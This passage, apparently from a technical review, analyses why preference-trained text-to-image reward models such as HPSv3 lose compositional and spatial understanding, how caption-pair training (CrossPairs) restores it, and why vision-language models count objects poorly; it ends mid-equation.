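For the new comparisons, between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. Annotators qualified by choosing correctly on at least 16 of 20 pairs that professional artists had labelled. The instructions list detail, artistry and aesthetics among the things to weigh, and include the line "do not only consider the text and image correlation". Agreement with the prompt is still one of the paper's three stated criteria, but a more attractive picture can outweigh it. In two examples from Ma and colleagues, annotators took 9.6 and 5.7 seconds on average, which is little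 time to check every object and relation in a detailed prompt.

These labels suit predicting overall preference, and HPSv3 does that well. On the HPDv3 test set, it agrees with people 76.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for HPSv2. Its ranking of image generators by average score has a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking, compared with 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.30 for CLIP.

### Comparison with a VLM that had no preference training

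Su and colleagues compared HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they took to be HPSv3's backbone. Qwen's score for an image was the probability that it answered "Yes" to "Is this a good image of: c?", where c is the caption.

HPSv3 predicts human choices better than the untrained model, with a preference accuracy of 66.8% on ImageRewardDB compared with 56.6%. Some of that gain may come from HPSv3's training data, which included 120,000 pairs from the same source.

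The shared-image test gives the opposite result. On Winoground, the untrained model scores 83.4% and HPSv3 66.9%. On WhatsUp the scores are 97.0% and 85.9%, and on CV-Bench's relations 89.2% and 79.1%. The gaps are largest on the three parts of SugarCrepe, at between 17 and 24 points. The untrained model scores above 95% on all three, while HPSv3 scores 79.9% when the wrong caption adds something, 78.2% when it replaces something and 72.1% when it swaps two things.

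HPSv3 still judges position much better than the older scorers. But CLIP and ImageReward both beat it by at least 10 points when the caption adds an object that isn't in the image, even though neither can reliably distinguish left from right. This is odd, because a model that can locate a mug should easily detect that a caption mentions a missing teapot.

The untrained model averages 89.4% over all the shared-image tests and CLIP averages 68.2%, yet CLIP is marginally better at predicting the choices in ImageRewardDB (57.1% against 56.6%). The readout could explain this, because two decent images may both get a "Yes" probability near 1, where small differences mean little. It could also be that people's choices in this dataset seldom depend on relations and attributes, in which case preference training would do little to preserve the model's ability to judge them.

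However, the comparison starts from the wrong model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The HPSv3 paper and the training settings that Ma and colleagues released with HPSv3 both list the backbone as Qwen2-VL-7B, the predecessor of that model. The metadata on HPSv3's web page lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which may have caused the confusion.

The measured gap therefore includes whatever Qwen's developers improved between versions. That improvement is modest on other benchmarks. On *ASTERISM* (2026), which tests whether models given several images use all of them, Qwen2-VL-7B scores 37.3 and its successor about 40.5. On *FewMMBench* (2026), which tests learning from a few examples, the newer model is mostly a few points ahead. A difference this small could account for part of the gap on position, but it seems insufficient to explain the gap on SugarCrepe.

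### The same model before and after

Su and colleagues' own training runs avoid the mismatch. They added a linear head with random initial weights to Qwen3-2B, a VLM with 2 billion parameters, and trained the model on ImageRewardDB with the Bradley-Terry loss. They updated only the head and the last nine layers of the language model, which hold about a third of the language model's parameters, and kept the image encoder frozen.

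They repeated the experiment with SmolVLM2-2.2B, which is similar in size but uses a different language model and takes in images differently. In the table, "before" means the original model with "Yes" as the readout, and "after" means the trained model with its new head. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Qwen3-2B, before | Qwen3-2B, after | SmolVLM2, before | SmolVLM2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
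| Preference accuracy (ImageRewardDB) | 55.3 | 66.3 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| SugarCrepe, something added | 98.2 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 89.4 |
| SugarCrepe, something replaced | 94.2 | 88.1 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| SugarCrepe, two things swapped | 93.4 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 71.4 |
| CV-Bench relations | 87.3 | 78.9 | 69.0 | 55.5 |
| WhatsUp | 91.2 | 73.2 | 76.4 | 59.8 |
| Average of all shared-image tests, counting included | 85.4 | 78.4 | 76.1 | 69.4 |

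Both averages fall by about 7 points, so comparing the wrong versions of Qwen is unlikely to fully explain HPSv3's drop. Position scores fall most in both models, by 18 and 17 points on WhatsUp.

A weak encoder can't be the whole explanation. The image encoder was frozen, so it supplied the same information before and after training, and before training that information was enough for Qwen3-2B to score 91% on WhatsUp. The problem arose after the encoder, in the layers that combine image and text or in the head.

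SmolVLM2 and Qwen3-2B lost about the same amount of visual understanding, even though SmolVLM2 gained less than 3 points of preference accuracy and Qwen3-2B gained 11. Learning people's preferences therefore doesn't fully explain the loss either.

### Four attempts to keep the original abilities

Su and colleagues assumed that the backbone was forgetting, and tried four methods of preventing it with Qwen3-2B.

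One method was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, full training adjusts 4 million numbers, a rank-8 update 32,000 and a rank-2 update 8,000. Limiting how much the model changes should reduce how much it forgets. Su and colleagues applied LoRA to the same nine layers and found that rank 8 preserved slightly more visual understanding than full training but lost some preference accuracy. Rank 2 preserved a little more understanding and lost a little more accuracy.

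They also tried fully training the last four layers instead of nine, on the theory that earlier layers hold more general abilities. The result was similar to rank 2. None of these versions came close to the original model's visual understanding.

Another method was to merge the trained model with the original by averaging their weights:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × original weights + λ × trained weights

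Researchers have used such averages to recover abilities that fine-tuning damaged. For this experiment, Su and colleagues first trained the head alone for one pass through the data, which helps keep the later weights close enough to the originals for averaging to work. The original model has no reward head, so every mixture used the trained one. Preference accuracy was highest with no merging (λ = 1). Visual understanding fell below a straight line between the two endpoints and was especially poor at small λ, where the backbone is almost entirely the original.

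The last method dispensed with the new head. Su and colleagues kept the probability of "Yes" as the score and trained it directly on the preference pairs. With P⁺ for the preferred image and P⁻ for the rejected one, the loss was

loss = −log σ(P⁺ − P⁻)

This preserved visual understanding much better. It stayed near the original level early in training, declined only mildly afterwards, and at every stage was well above that of the model with the new head. But preference accuracy ended about 2 points lower.

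### Forgotten, or never read out

The readout changed along with the weights, so the 7-point drop has several possible explanations. Training may have damaged the backbone, or the backbone may still hold the information while the new head gives it too little weight. The head may also have a fixed bias toward certain captions, which ordinary preference training does not correct.

The "Yes" experiment used the same readout before and after training. The decline was mild even with preference data and a form of the Bradley-Terry loss, so most of the 7-point drop in the other model seems to depend on the new head. We can't tell from this whether the head misses information that is still there, or whether training a head from random weights disrupts the layers beneath it.

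The loss also behaves differently in the two cases, which complicates the comparison. A regression head can output scores any distance apart, but probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so P⁺ − P⁻ can't exceed 1. The predicted chance that people prefer one image therefore can't exceed σ(1), or 73%. Even a 65% chance requires a gap of 0.62 between the two probabilities, such as 0.81 and 0.19.

Training also has little effect on confident answers, because the sensitivity of P to the model's internal score for "Yes" is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.01 when P is 0.99. This could explain both why the model kept its visual understanding and why it fitted human preferences less well, even if "Yes" is not a better readout in itself. Applying the loss to the log-odds of "Yes", log(P / (1 − P)), would remove the ceiling and make the comparison fairer.

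The 2-point deficit may not be permanent either. *RewardDance* (2025), which also uses the probability of "yes" as an image reward, reports that the reward improves consistently as models grow from 1 to 26 billion parameters.

Several of Su and colleagues' other results seem to fit a readout problem better than forgetting. With the new head, early checkpoints had worse visual understanding than later ones, and Su and colleagues conclude that the forgetting isn't simply overfitting. But if the backbone were slowly forgetting, the early checkpoints should be the best, as they were with "Yes". A head that starts from random weights scores at chance and has to learn which features to use, so its early results should be poor.

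If forgetting is the main cause, it is also a little surprising that even limiting the update to rank 2 with LoRA did not protect the model. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because a small update can still do damage.

The merging experiment is stronger evidence. At small λ the backbone is nearly the original, which answers these questions well when the readout is "Yes", but the trained head performed especially poorly. So a reward head can perform poorly even when its backbone has forgotten almost nothing. The result can't show what the head misses in its own backbone, because the head had learned to work with different weights.

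*VladVA* (2024), on fine-tuning VLMs for tasks such as matching images to captions, gives a further reason for caution. It reports results for Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller relative of HPSv3's backbone, apparently used to turn images and captions into vectors for comparison. The model scored between 56% and 90% on the different parts of SugarCrepe before it was trained for this kind of comparison, and between 77% and 98% afterward. Fine-tuning could have added some of that ability, but the vectors a VLM produces without such training clearly aren't a reliable guide to what it can learn to distinguish.

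A bias toward longer captions might explain HPSv3's odd result on added objects. In those items, the wrong caption is the right one with something extra, so it is usually longer. If HPSv3 scored longer captions higher, it would repeatedly rank the wrong caption above the right one, even if it encoded the image accurately. The "Yes" readout is partly protected from this bias because it starts from a scale on which matching captions tend to score higher.

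Comparing pairs of images made for the same prompt would avoid the problem. Su and colleagues ran such a test, MJ-Bench, but only on models that had already had preference training, so it can't measure what the training removed.

Two simple experiments could distinguish between the remaining explanations. One is to ask the trained backbone the yes-or-no question again. If it still answers correctly, the information survived training and the head isn't using it. The other is to freeze the original backbone and train only a new head on the preference pairs, so that any drop must come from the head. Su and colleagues trained such a head as the first stage of the merging experiment, but did not report separate visual results for it.

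The fix depends on whether the backbone still encodes the information. If it doesn't, the backbone has to relearn it. If it does, the head may only need training examples in which the score depends on that information, such as one image paired with a correct and an incorrect caption.

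## Training on one image with two captions

The preference-trained models may misjudge relations because their training pairs rarely depended on relations. Su and colleagues tested this by adding pairs that do, which they call CrossPairs. Each consists of one image with a correct and an incorrect caption, the same format as the shared-image test.

### What cancels in each kind of pair

Let a(x) be an image's average score over all captions, and let d(x, c) be whatever a particular caption adds or subtracts:

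r(x, c) = a(x) + d(x, c)

Sharpness and good lighting help an image under almost any caption, so they mostly raise a(x), while having exactly four stop signs helps only under some captions and so belongs in d(x, c). *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) makes a related split for text reward models, separating the intention behind a prompt from features of the answer that don't depend on the prompt.

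For an ordinary pair, with images x⁺ and x⁻ and one prompt c, the margin in the Bradley-Terry loss is

[a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)] + [d(x⁺, c) − d(x⁻, c)]

Only the sum matters, so the model can lower the loss by learning what makes images attractive, by learning to check the caption, or both. For one image x with a correct caption c⁺ and an incorrect caption c⁻, the margin is

[a(x) + d(x, c⁺)] − [a(x) + d(x, c⁻)] = d(x, c⁺) − d(x, c⁻)

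The image-only part cancels, and a better sense of what looks attractive no longer lowers the loss.

Suppose a reward model gives polished images 3 extra points but has barely learned to count, adding 0.2 points when the number of stop signs matches the caption and subtracting 0.2 when it doesn't. The last column below is 1 − σ(margin), the factor that scales each pair's gradient.

| Training pair | From polish | From the count | Margin | Strength of pull |
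|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two images, polished one has the right count | +3 | +0.4 | 3.4 | 0.03 |
| Two images, plain one has the right count | −3 | +0.4 | −2.6 | 0.93 |
| One image, captions with the right and wrong count | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The earlier example had 1,000 training pairs, 953 of the first type and 47 of the second, so the average pull toward counting is now about 0.07. A pair with one image and two captions pulls more than five times as hard, and would even if polish were worth 300 points. Its label is also easier to trust, because the wrong caption was made by changing a fact already recorded about the image.

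Although a(x) cancels in the loss, training on CrossPairs can still shift it because both parts of the score come from the same layers, and these pairs can't correct the shift. Training on them alone would not teach a model to score an attractive image above an ugly one, so the training set still needs ordinary pairs.

### The wording of the caption

Su and colleagues say that CrossPairs isolate the match between text and image. This is a little too strong, because d(x, c) also includes anything the model adds for the caption's wording regardless of the image. Call this b(c), and call the true match m(x, c), so that d(x, c) = b(c) + m(x, c). The margins then become:

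- two images, one prompt: difference in a + difference in m
- one image, two captions: difference in b + difference in m

A model can't use the image's polish to choose between the two captions in a CrossPair, but if wrong captions tend to be longer or odder, it can learn to spot them from their wording alone. Only m lowers the loss on both kinds of pair, which is another reason to mix them.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that wording can dominate what a reward model learns. The researchers froze a Qwen3-VL backbone and trained only a linear head to score a real caption above a wrong one for the same image. When every wrong caption came from a different image, the head reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse than the untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench, which tests judgements about VLM answers. The researchers attribute this to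 length and style. A head trained to prefer human captions to a VLM's captions scored 36% on the same benchmark, well below chance.

Changing a single fact in the caption, such as a fence's color from red to blue, worked much better but did not remove the problem. In about a third of these pairs, the wrong caption was slightly shorter, by 5% on average. Heads trained on this kind of data learned opposite preferences about length. On a part of the benchmark where answer length largely decides the result, the head with a 2-billion-parameter backbone scored 99.8%, while the one with an 8-billion-parameter backbone scored 19%.

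### The CrossPairs mixture

Su and colleagues made their pairs from five existing datasets whose images had captions or questions with known answers, so they needed no new images or annotators.

| Source | Pairs | Images | How they made the wrong caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 8,750 | Rendered geometric shapes | Swap attributes between objects |
| SpatialSense | 9,712 | Photographs | Reverse the relation, such as left/right |
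| VSR | 6,664 | Photographs | Reverse the relation |
| TallyQA | 10,318 | Photographs of complex scenes | Change the count by one |
| ColorSwap | 2,000 | AI-generated images | Swap colours between objects |
| ImageRewardDB | 119,765 | Two generated images per prompt | None (ordinary preference pairs) |

The mixture has 157,209 pairs, of which 76% are ordinary pairs from ImageRewardDB. The proportions reflect the sizes of the sources, and Su and colleagues did not investigate what ratio works best or whether it should change with more preference data.

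ColorSwap, the source of the black mug with red liquid, protects well against the wording shortcut because, as in Winoground, the wrong caption for each image is the right caption for its partner. Suppose a model scores one of the two mug captions 2 points higher whatever the image shows. Its loss is 0.13 on one image and 2.13 on the other, an average of 1.13. A model with no preference between the captions has a loss of 0.69, so training pushes the bias toward zero.

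Reversed relations are easier to guess from the text alone. "A lamp above a table" is probably true more often than "a lamp below a table", so a model could do better than chance without using the image. Su and colleagues report no text-only check of their training captions.

### The same scorer with and without CrossPairs

To measure the effect of the new pairs, Su and colleagues repeated their Qwen3-2B training run, changing only the training data from ImageRewardDB alone to the full mixture. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the original model's "Yes" probability as the baseline. The last row is recalculated from their figures.

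| Test | Original model | Preference pairs only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy (ImageRewardDB) | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| SugarCrepe, something added | 98.2 | 93.7 | 97.5 |
| SugarCrepe, something replaced | 94.2 | 88.1 | 92.8 |
| SugarCrepe, two things swapped | 93.4 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| WhatsUp | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| CV-Bench relations | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
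| Average of all eight shared-image tests | 85.4 | 78.4 | 85.3 |
| Average without the two counting tests | 90.0 | 80.9 | 86.8 |

Preference accuracy did not change, and average visual understanding returned almost exactly to its original level. But that recovery depends on counting, where the mixture raised the model well above its original level. Excluding the two counting tests, CrossPairs restored just under two thirds of the visual understanding lost in preference training.

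Accuracy on CV-Bench relations fell by another 4.4 points, even though more than 16,000 of the added pairs concern relations between objects and accuracy on WhatsUp, which also tests position, rose by 19 points. Su and colleagues write that training on preferences alone lowered accuracy on CV-Bench relations by 19.0 points, but their table shows a loss of 8.4. The figure of 19.0 matches the gap between the two trained models on WhatsUp, so they may have attributed it to the wrong test. They report one figure per model and no variation between training runs, so chance could explain part of the drop.

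With SmolVLM2 as the backbone, accuracy on CV-Bench relations rose from 55.5% to 62.9%, so CrossPairs does not always cause the drop. The model's average visual understanding rose from 69.4% to 73.6%, still below the 76.1% it scored before any training. Its preference accuracy went from 58.4% to 58.8%.

All these tests have the same format as the new training pairs, and several use the same kinds of edits. The images come from different datasets, but a model could still improve on the tests by learning how wrong captions are usually worded. MJ-Bench is a better check because it compares two images generated for the same prompt. In its alignment section, human labels mark which image follows the prompt more closely.

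Training on the mixture raised MJ-Bench accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0%. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points on spatial items, 4.4 on attributes and 4.7 on objects. It also rose by 6.9 points on actions, although none of the wrong captions in the mixture altered an action, so the model seems to have learned something general about matching images to text.

An earlier attempt at the same idea had a smaller effect. In *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues added 70,000 pairs to the training data of their scorer, LLaVA-Reward. For each well-matched image and prompt, they searched ImageRewardDB for the most similar other prompt or image and used it as the wrong option. Leaving these pairs out lowered accuracy on MJ-Bench's alignment section from 66.1% to 64.5%. The most similar prompt in a dataset can still differ in many words, so a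 model may be able to reject it without checking which attribute belongs to which object. Some of these prompts may also fit the image.

The comparison by Su and colleagues is good evidence that the preference data cause much of the failure. When they changed only the data, the same kind of linear head became much better at judging relations and attributes. The test could be stricter, because the mixture has 31% more pairs and so takes more training steps over three passes. But the number of pairs alone is unlikely to explain the gain, since HPSv3 had about ten times as many and did worse on the shared-image tests.

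The comparison also does not show whether the nine trainable layers relearned the relations or the head learned to use information that was already there. Li and colleagues kept the whole backbone fixed, so their result bears on the second possibility. Their linear head scored 3 to 5 points higher when trained on 15,000 pairs of edited captions than on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a curated set of preferences between VLM answers. A linear head can therefore learn useful judgements from a fixed backbone when the training examples require them. Their 4-billion-parameter model was also 5.8 points more accurate when the head used an intermediate layer instead of the last one, so some of the failures may come from the usual practice of attaching the head to the last layer.

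### Would ordinary question answering do as well?

Su and colleagues tested whether any training on the five datasets would have preserved the model's abilities by turning the same images and facts into ordinary language-model exercises. The model completed counting questions with a number, marked statements about relations true or false, chose between two ColorSwap captions and wrote captions for CLEVR scenes. The preference pairs still trained the reward head with the Bradley-Terry loss. Yang and colleagues use a related idea, a loss on written explanations.

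With question answering, average visual understanding reached 82.2%, compared with 78.4% for preference pairs alone and 85.3% for CrossPairs. Preference accuracy was 65.2%, about a point below both. Question answering trailed CrossPairs most on WhatsUp (80.8% against 92.2%), followed by Winoground (66.6% against 71.6%), but was slightly ahead on CV-Bench relations.

The question-answering loss trains the backbone through its language output and never trains the reward head directly. It still recovered more than half of what CrossPairs did, so protecting the backbone seems to help, and preference training probably damages some of the backbone's visual understanding. The rest of the gain may require examples where the reward has to change with the caption, which only CrossPairs provide.

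CrossPairs are also simpler to use because they need no second loss, and they work with models that can't generate text, such as CLIP. Koishigarina and colleagues followed much the same principle when they repaired CLIP by training a single matrix on captions with swapped attributes. However, Su and colleagues trained only scalar scorers on the mixture, so it is unknown whether CrossPairs would help a generative reward model or one that compares two images directly.

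### Choosing images and training generators

To test best-of-n selection, Su and colleagues generated 50 images for each GenEval prompt and had each reward model pick one. With the fast generator SD-Turbo, the model trained on the mixture picked a correct image 64.5% of the time, followed by HPSv3 at 62.4%. With FLUX.1-Schnell, a stronger generator, the model trained on the mixture reached 78.1%, followed by plain CLIP at 75.7%.

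These leads are small, and they shrink when there are fewer images to choose from. Su and colleagues estimated the noise by drawing random subsets of the 50 images. They say their lead on SD-Turbo exceeds two standard deviations from n = 16 upward, but at n = 16 their table shows 61.0% against 59.5% for ImageReward, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The lead reaches two standard deviations at n = 30. The same model without CrossPairs was only slightly worse at selection, and only for some generators and values of n. Question answering did equally well up to n = 16 and was about a point behind at n = 50.

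The difference between the two scorers was much clearer in reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, using the DiffusionNFT algorithm. GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50 with the scorer trained on preferences alone, but rose to 61.5% with the scorer trained on the mixture. A second generator, SANA, did not improve with the preference-only scorer but reached about 56% with the other.

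Both scorers predict human choices equally well on ImageRewardDB, so preference accuracy would not have revealed this difference. It shows up in RL but hardly at all in selection, likely because all 50 candidates come from the same unchanged generator and are probably about equally polished. Under RL the generator changes, and it can keep raising a(x) while getting more of the prompt wrong. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper's error analysis doesn't cover the RL runs. The runs also used only 10 denoising steps and switched off guidance, a standard technique for making images follow their prompts more closely. Su and colleagues chose this setup knowing that it gives poor images at the start, which leaves unusually large room for improvement.

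The generator trained with the mixed scorer also had the highest average over colour, position and number on T2I-CompBench, another test of complex prompts. It beat the alternatives on position and number and roughly matched the strongest of them on colour.

Better checking of the prompt doesn't seem to have made the images look much worse. On 500 pairs from Pick-a-Pic that neither scorer had trained on, the scorer trained on the mixture had 63.6% preference accuracy and the one trained on preference data alone had 63.2%, a difference of two pairs. An automatic predictor of aesthetic quality gave the Stable Diffusion images an average of 6.42 both with and without CrossPairs. For SANA, the averages were 6.41 with CrossPairs and 6.50 without. These averages come from a model, so they are weaker evidence than human comparisons would be.

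### Two images from an edited prompt

Another way to weaken the polish shortcut is to keep two images per prompt but make them equally polished. In *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built more than 80,000 such pairs. GPT-5 wrote prompts with several spatial relations, then changed one or more of the relations in each prompt. One prompt places a frying pan on the left burner of a stove and a kettle on the right, and its edited version switches them. The same image generator drew both versions, and the two images were paired under the original prompt for training.

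People then checked the images and discarded a pair if the first image clearly didn't match the original prompt, or if the second had the same layout as the first despite the edited prompt. A later dataset, described in *Getting Space Right* (2026), was built in a similar way but used a large VLM to check the images. This is cheaper, but the VLM's mistakes about position can end up in the labels.

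Unlike in CrossPairs, a(x⁺) − a(x⁻) isn't zero in these pairs, but it should average roughly zero. One image may happen to look better than the other, which adds noise but doesn't help the model predict which image is right. A bias could remain if edited prompts describe less natural arrangements, since the generator might draw those less well. One remedy would be to use each pair twice, with the second image as the winner under the edited prompt. This would require checking that the second image matches the edited prompt, because people confirmed only that its layout differed from the first image's.

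A test of 365 pairs that Tang and colleagues made in the same way gives some evidence that the construction works. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2.1, which give polished images higher scores but don't measure position reliably, scored 47.9%, 50.9% and 46.3%. If the correct images had usually been more attractive, these models should have done better than chance.

SpatialScore, which Tang and colleagues trained on their pairs, judged 95.8% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 65.2% for HPSv3, 89.0% for GPT-5 and 95.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B with small low-rank updates and, like HPSv3, predicts a mean and a spread. Its lead over Gemini is two or three pairs, and the test images came from the same three generators as the training data. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to judge fairly complicated layouts while scoring one image at a time.

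The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 60.2%, below HPSv3, although it was far ahead of HPSv3 on the shared-image test. In Tang and colleagues' test, the model saw both images and chose one, while Su and colleagues used its probability of "Yes" for one image and one caption. The prompts here are also much longer. The gain from 60.2% to 95.8% therefore combines new data with a new way of getting a score from the model, and the paper doesn't compare the result with a version trained on ordinary preference pairs.

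RL with SpatialScore also improved the generator, raising the GenEval accuracy of FLUX.1-dev from 65% to 78%. Accuracy on position rose from 19% to 37%. Accuracy on matching colours to objects rose from 45% to 66%, even though the edits had mostly changed where things were. On DPG-Bench, which uses longer prompts, the overall score rose from 82.9 to 85.0.

Li and colleagues trained heads on both kinds of pair to choose among 12 images generated by Qwen-Image. On 160 difficult prompts, a random choice was correct 76.5% of the time. A head trained only on edited captions did 6.5 points worse than random. Heads trained on pairs of images, generated from an original and an edited prompt with the same random seed, did 2.5 points better than random, about as well as CLIP. The caption-trained head may have failed partly because it was trained on the vectors of caption words but applied to the vectors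 of images. Its failure would also be expected if caption pairs leave a(x) unconstrained, since the head can then favour some images for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

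## Counting objects

Training on examples that pair one image with two captions mostly restored abilities that the reward model had lost during preference training. On CV-Bench's counting questions, however, the scorer trained on CrossPairs did 11 points better than the original VLM, which had never been good at counting.

### Why one pooled vector holds a faint count

An image encoder divides a picture into patches and computes a vector for each. A scorer like CLIP needs a single vector for the whole picture, so it uses attention to take a weighted average of the patch vectors, with weights that add up to 1. *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* (Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2018) explains why this makes counting difficult. Its example compares a picture of one cat on a clean background with a picture of two copies of that cat side by side. The single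 cat gets a weight of 1, and the two cats get 0.5 each. The average of two identical vectors is the same vector, so both pictures end up with the same representation.

If the background also gets some weight, part of the count survives. As an illustration, suppose a picture has n identical stop signs, each filling one patch. Before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, each sign has a weight of 10 and the whole background has a weight of 10. The signs' share of the average is then

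10n / (10n + 10)

A second sign raises the share by 0.167, from 0.5 to 0.667, but an eighth raises it by only 0.014, from 0.875 to 0.889. A slightly busier background could easily shift the share by that much.

Summing instead of averaging wouldn't help CLIP. The sum would be a longer vector when there are more signs, but it would point in the same direction as the average, and cosine similarity ignores length.

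Real encoders are more capable than the one in this illustration. A patch's vector also depends on its position, so signs in different places produce different vectors. Encoders also have many layers, in which patches exchange information before the final average. For example, an early layer could mark whether a sign has another sign to its left, and later layers could magnify a small difference like the one between 0.875 and 0.889. So the illustration gives a reason to expect large counts to be harder than small ones, but it doesn't show that a single vector can't hold a count.

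### Two counting tests that disagree

Two of Su and colleagues' shared-image tests involve counting, one from CV-Bench and one from CountBench. Besides the scorers already discussed, they tested three that rely more on a VLM's language abilities. VQAScore asks a VLM whether the image matches the prompt and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, without any preference training. UnifiedReward writes a rating as text, and UnifiedReward-Think writes out its reasoning first. All results are percentages, and guessing gives 50%.

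| Scorer | CV-Bench count | CountBench |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.8 | 82.6 |
| ImageReward | 55.6 | 63.4 |
| PickScore | 52.8 | 73.8 |
| HPSv2 | 56.2 | 79.9 |
| HPSv3 | 62.7 | 87.2 |
| VQAScore | 63.4 | 66.0 |
| UnifiedReward | 59.5 | 71.8 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 63.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 70.5 | 85.9 |

On CV-Bench, CLIP scores not far above chance, and PickScore may not beat chance. On CountBench, CLIP appears to count fairly well and beats VQAScore by almost 17 points. HPSv3 trails Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Su and colleagues took to be its backbone, by 7.8 points on CV-Bench but leads it by 1.3 points on CountBench, or about seven of the 540 images.

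The images are one likely reason for the disagreement. According to *Cambrian-1*, CV-Bench's 788 counting questions use photographs from COCO and ADE20K, two standard collections of labelled scenes. People checked the questions and removed those with an ambiguous count, but some still depend on what counts as one object. In an example in *OmniTaskonomy* (2026), the question is how many walls are in the image, and the reference answer is one. CV-Bench also includes questions where the right answer is zero, which test whether an object is present.

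CountBench consists of web images in which the objects are clearly visible. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* notes that as the count rises, a larger share of the images are simple two-dimensional collections of objects instead of real scenes. This probably makes large numbers of objects easier to count than they would be in an ordinary photograph.

Some CountBench items may also be solvable without counting. One caption mentions "the seven moai at Ahu Akivi", a well-known group of statues that a model could associate with the number seven. A model could also use digits in the picture. When the CountBench researchers searched for images of "nine hearts", CLIP returned one that had eleven hearts and the number 9 written on it.

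The size of the error in the wrong caption probably matters too. If the right answer in CV-Bench is 4, the other options might be 2, 3, 5 and 6, so a wrong caption would be off by one or two. Su and colleagues don't say how they chose the wrong numbers for CountBench. If they drew them at random from two to ten, the wrong number would be off by 3.3 on average, and by one in 22% of cases.

A scorer could do well on such a test by counting very roughly. One that could only tell apart three sizes of group (two to four, five to seven, and eight to ten) would have to guess when the right and wrong numbers fell in the same group. It would still score 87.5% if the wrong numbers were random, about the same as HPSv3, but only a little over 60% if every wrong number were off by one.

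The usual way of scoring CountBench is harder. *CountCLIP* (2024), a replication of the original CountBench research, gives the model all nine captions for an image and checks whether the right one scores highest. The imaginary scorer would get only a third of the images right. CV-Bench seems the more relevant of the two tests for a reward model that has to reject an image of three stop signs when the prompt specifies four.

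### VLMs count poorly before any preference training

Before preference training, Qwen3-2B scored around 90% on the position tests but only 60.4% on counting in CV-Bench. After training, its score fell by 18 points on WhatsUp, one of the position tests, and by 1.4 points on counting. SmolVLM2's counting score fell by 3.3 points, from 62.6%. Both models improved slightly on CountBench. Preference training can't be the main reason these two scorers count badly, because they already counted badly before it.

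*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* suggests two reasons why models trained on web images and captions count poorly. The first is that captions rarely give exact numbers for groups of more than six objects, which people tend to describe as "a group of" or "many". In a collection of 400 million web images, the researchers found over 158,000 with captions that correctly gave the number of visible objects as "two", and around 100 for "ten". The second reason is that CLIP's training objective puts little weight on numbers, as well as on attributes.

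More recent VLMs still make counting errors. *FewMMBench* rates counting as hard and finds that newer or larger models don't reliably beat older or smaller ones. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) tested VLMs on simple geometric shapes and found that they had particular trouble when an image combined several types of shape. According to the summary in *CountVideoBench* (2026), the models counted reliably when there was only one type.

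Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) give more detailed figures for Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from 2025, in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*. They showed the model drawings of small Go boards with up to 20 black stones to count and some white stones to ignore, and let it reason in writing before answering. Its accuracy fell steeply above five stones and was close to zero by 15. It was still the best open model they could find for the task, as the others were already too inaccurate below ten stones. The experiment didn't include the strongest proprietary models of 2026, which may do better.

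To find out where counting fails, Pang and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect black stones in each patch of the image encoder's output, then added up the detections. The total was off by less than 0.1 stones on average, even where the model's own answers were badly wrong. They conclude that the model fails at the last step, when it turns a quantity into a number word, and not in the encoder.

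The probe shows that the encoder represents where the stones are. It is weaker evidence that the model represents the total, because the researchers added up the stones themselves. Each stone also lined up exactly with one of the model's visual tokens, which made the stones much easier to separate than cups on a crowded table.

*CountVideoBench* attributes more of the problem to the encoders, arguing that training on images and captions provides almost no supervision for number and that VLMs inherit this limitation. The two views seem compatible. An encoder could mark every object without representing how many there are, and later layers, which have seldom had to learn to add, would then have to compute the total.

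A second experiment by Pang and colleagues supports their explanation more directly. They trained a small model from scratch to count up to 49 stones in images and up to 99 characters in text. It counted stones perfectly up to 49, then dropped to 0% accuracy at 50, often answering "49" or a small number such as 5 or 6. But the model still had some information about quantities of stones it couldn't name. When asked whether a board had as many stones as a list had characters, it was right more than 70% of the time for much of the range from 50 to 99, compared with 50% for guessing.

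A scalar reward model doesn't have to output a count, but it still has to connect the word "four" in its prompt with the number of objects in the picture. The small model compared stones with a list of characters, so its success doesn't show that a reward model could make this connection.

### Captions that are wrong by one

Su and colleagues used the TallyQA pairs in their mixture to train this connection. In these pairs, the wrong caption's count is off by one.

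This is close to what the CountBench researchers did for CLIP in 2023. They added a loss that compares an image's similarity to its original caption, s⁺, with its similarity to a copy with a different number, s⁻:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻)) ] = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

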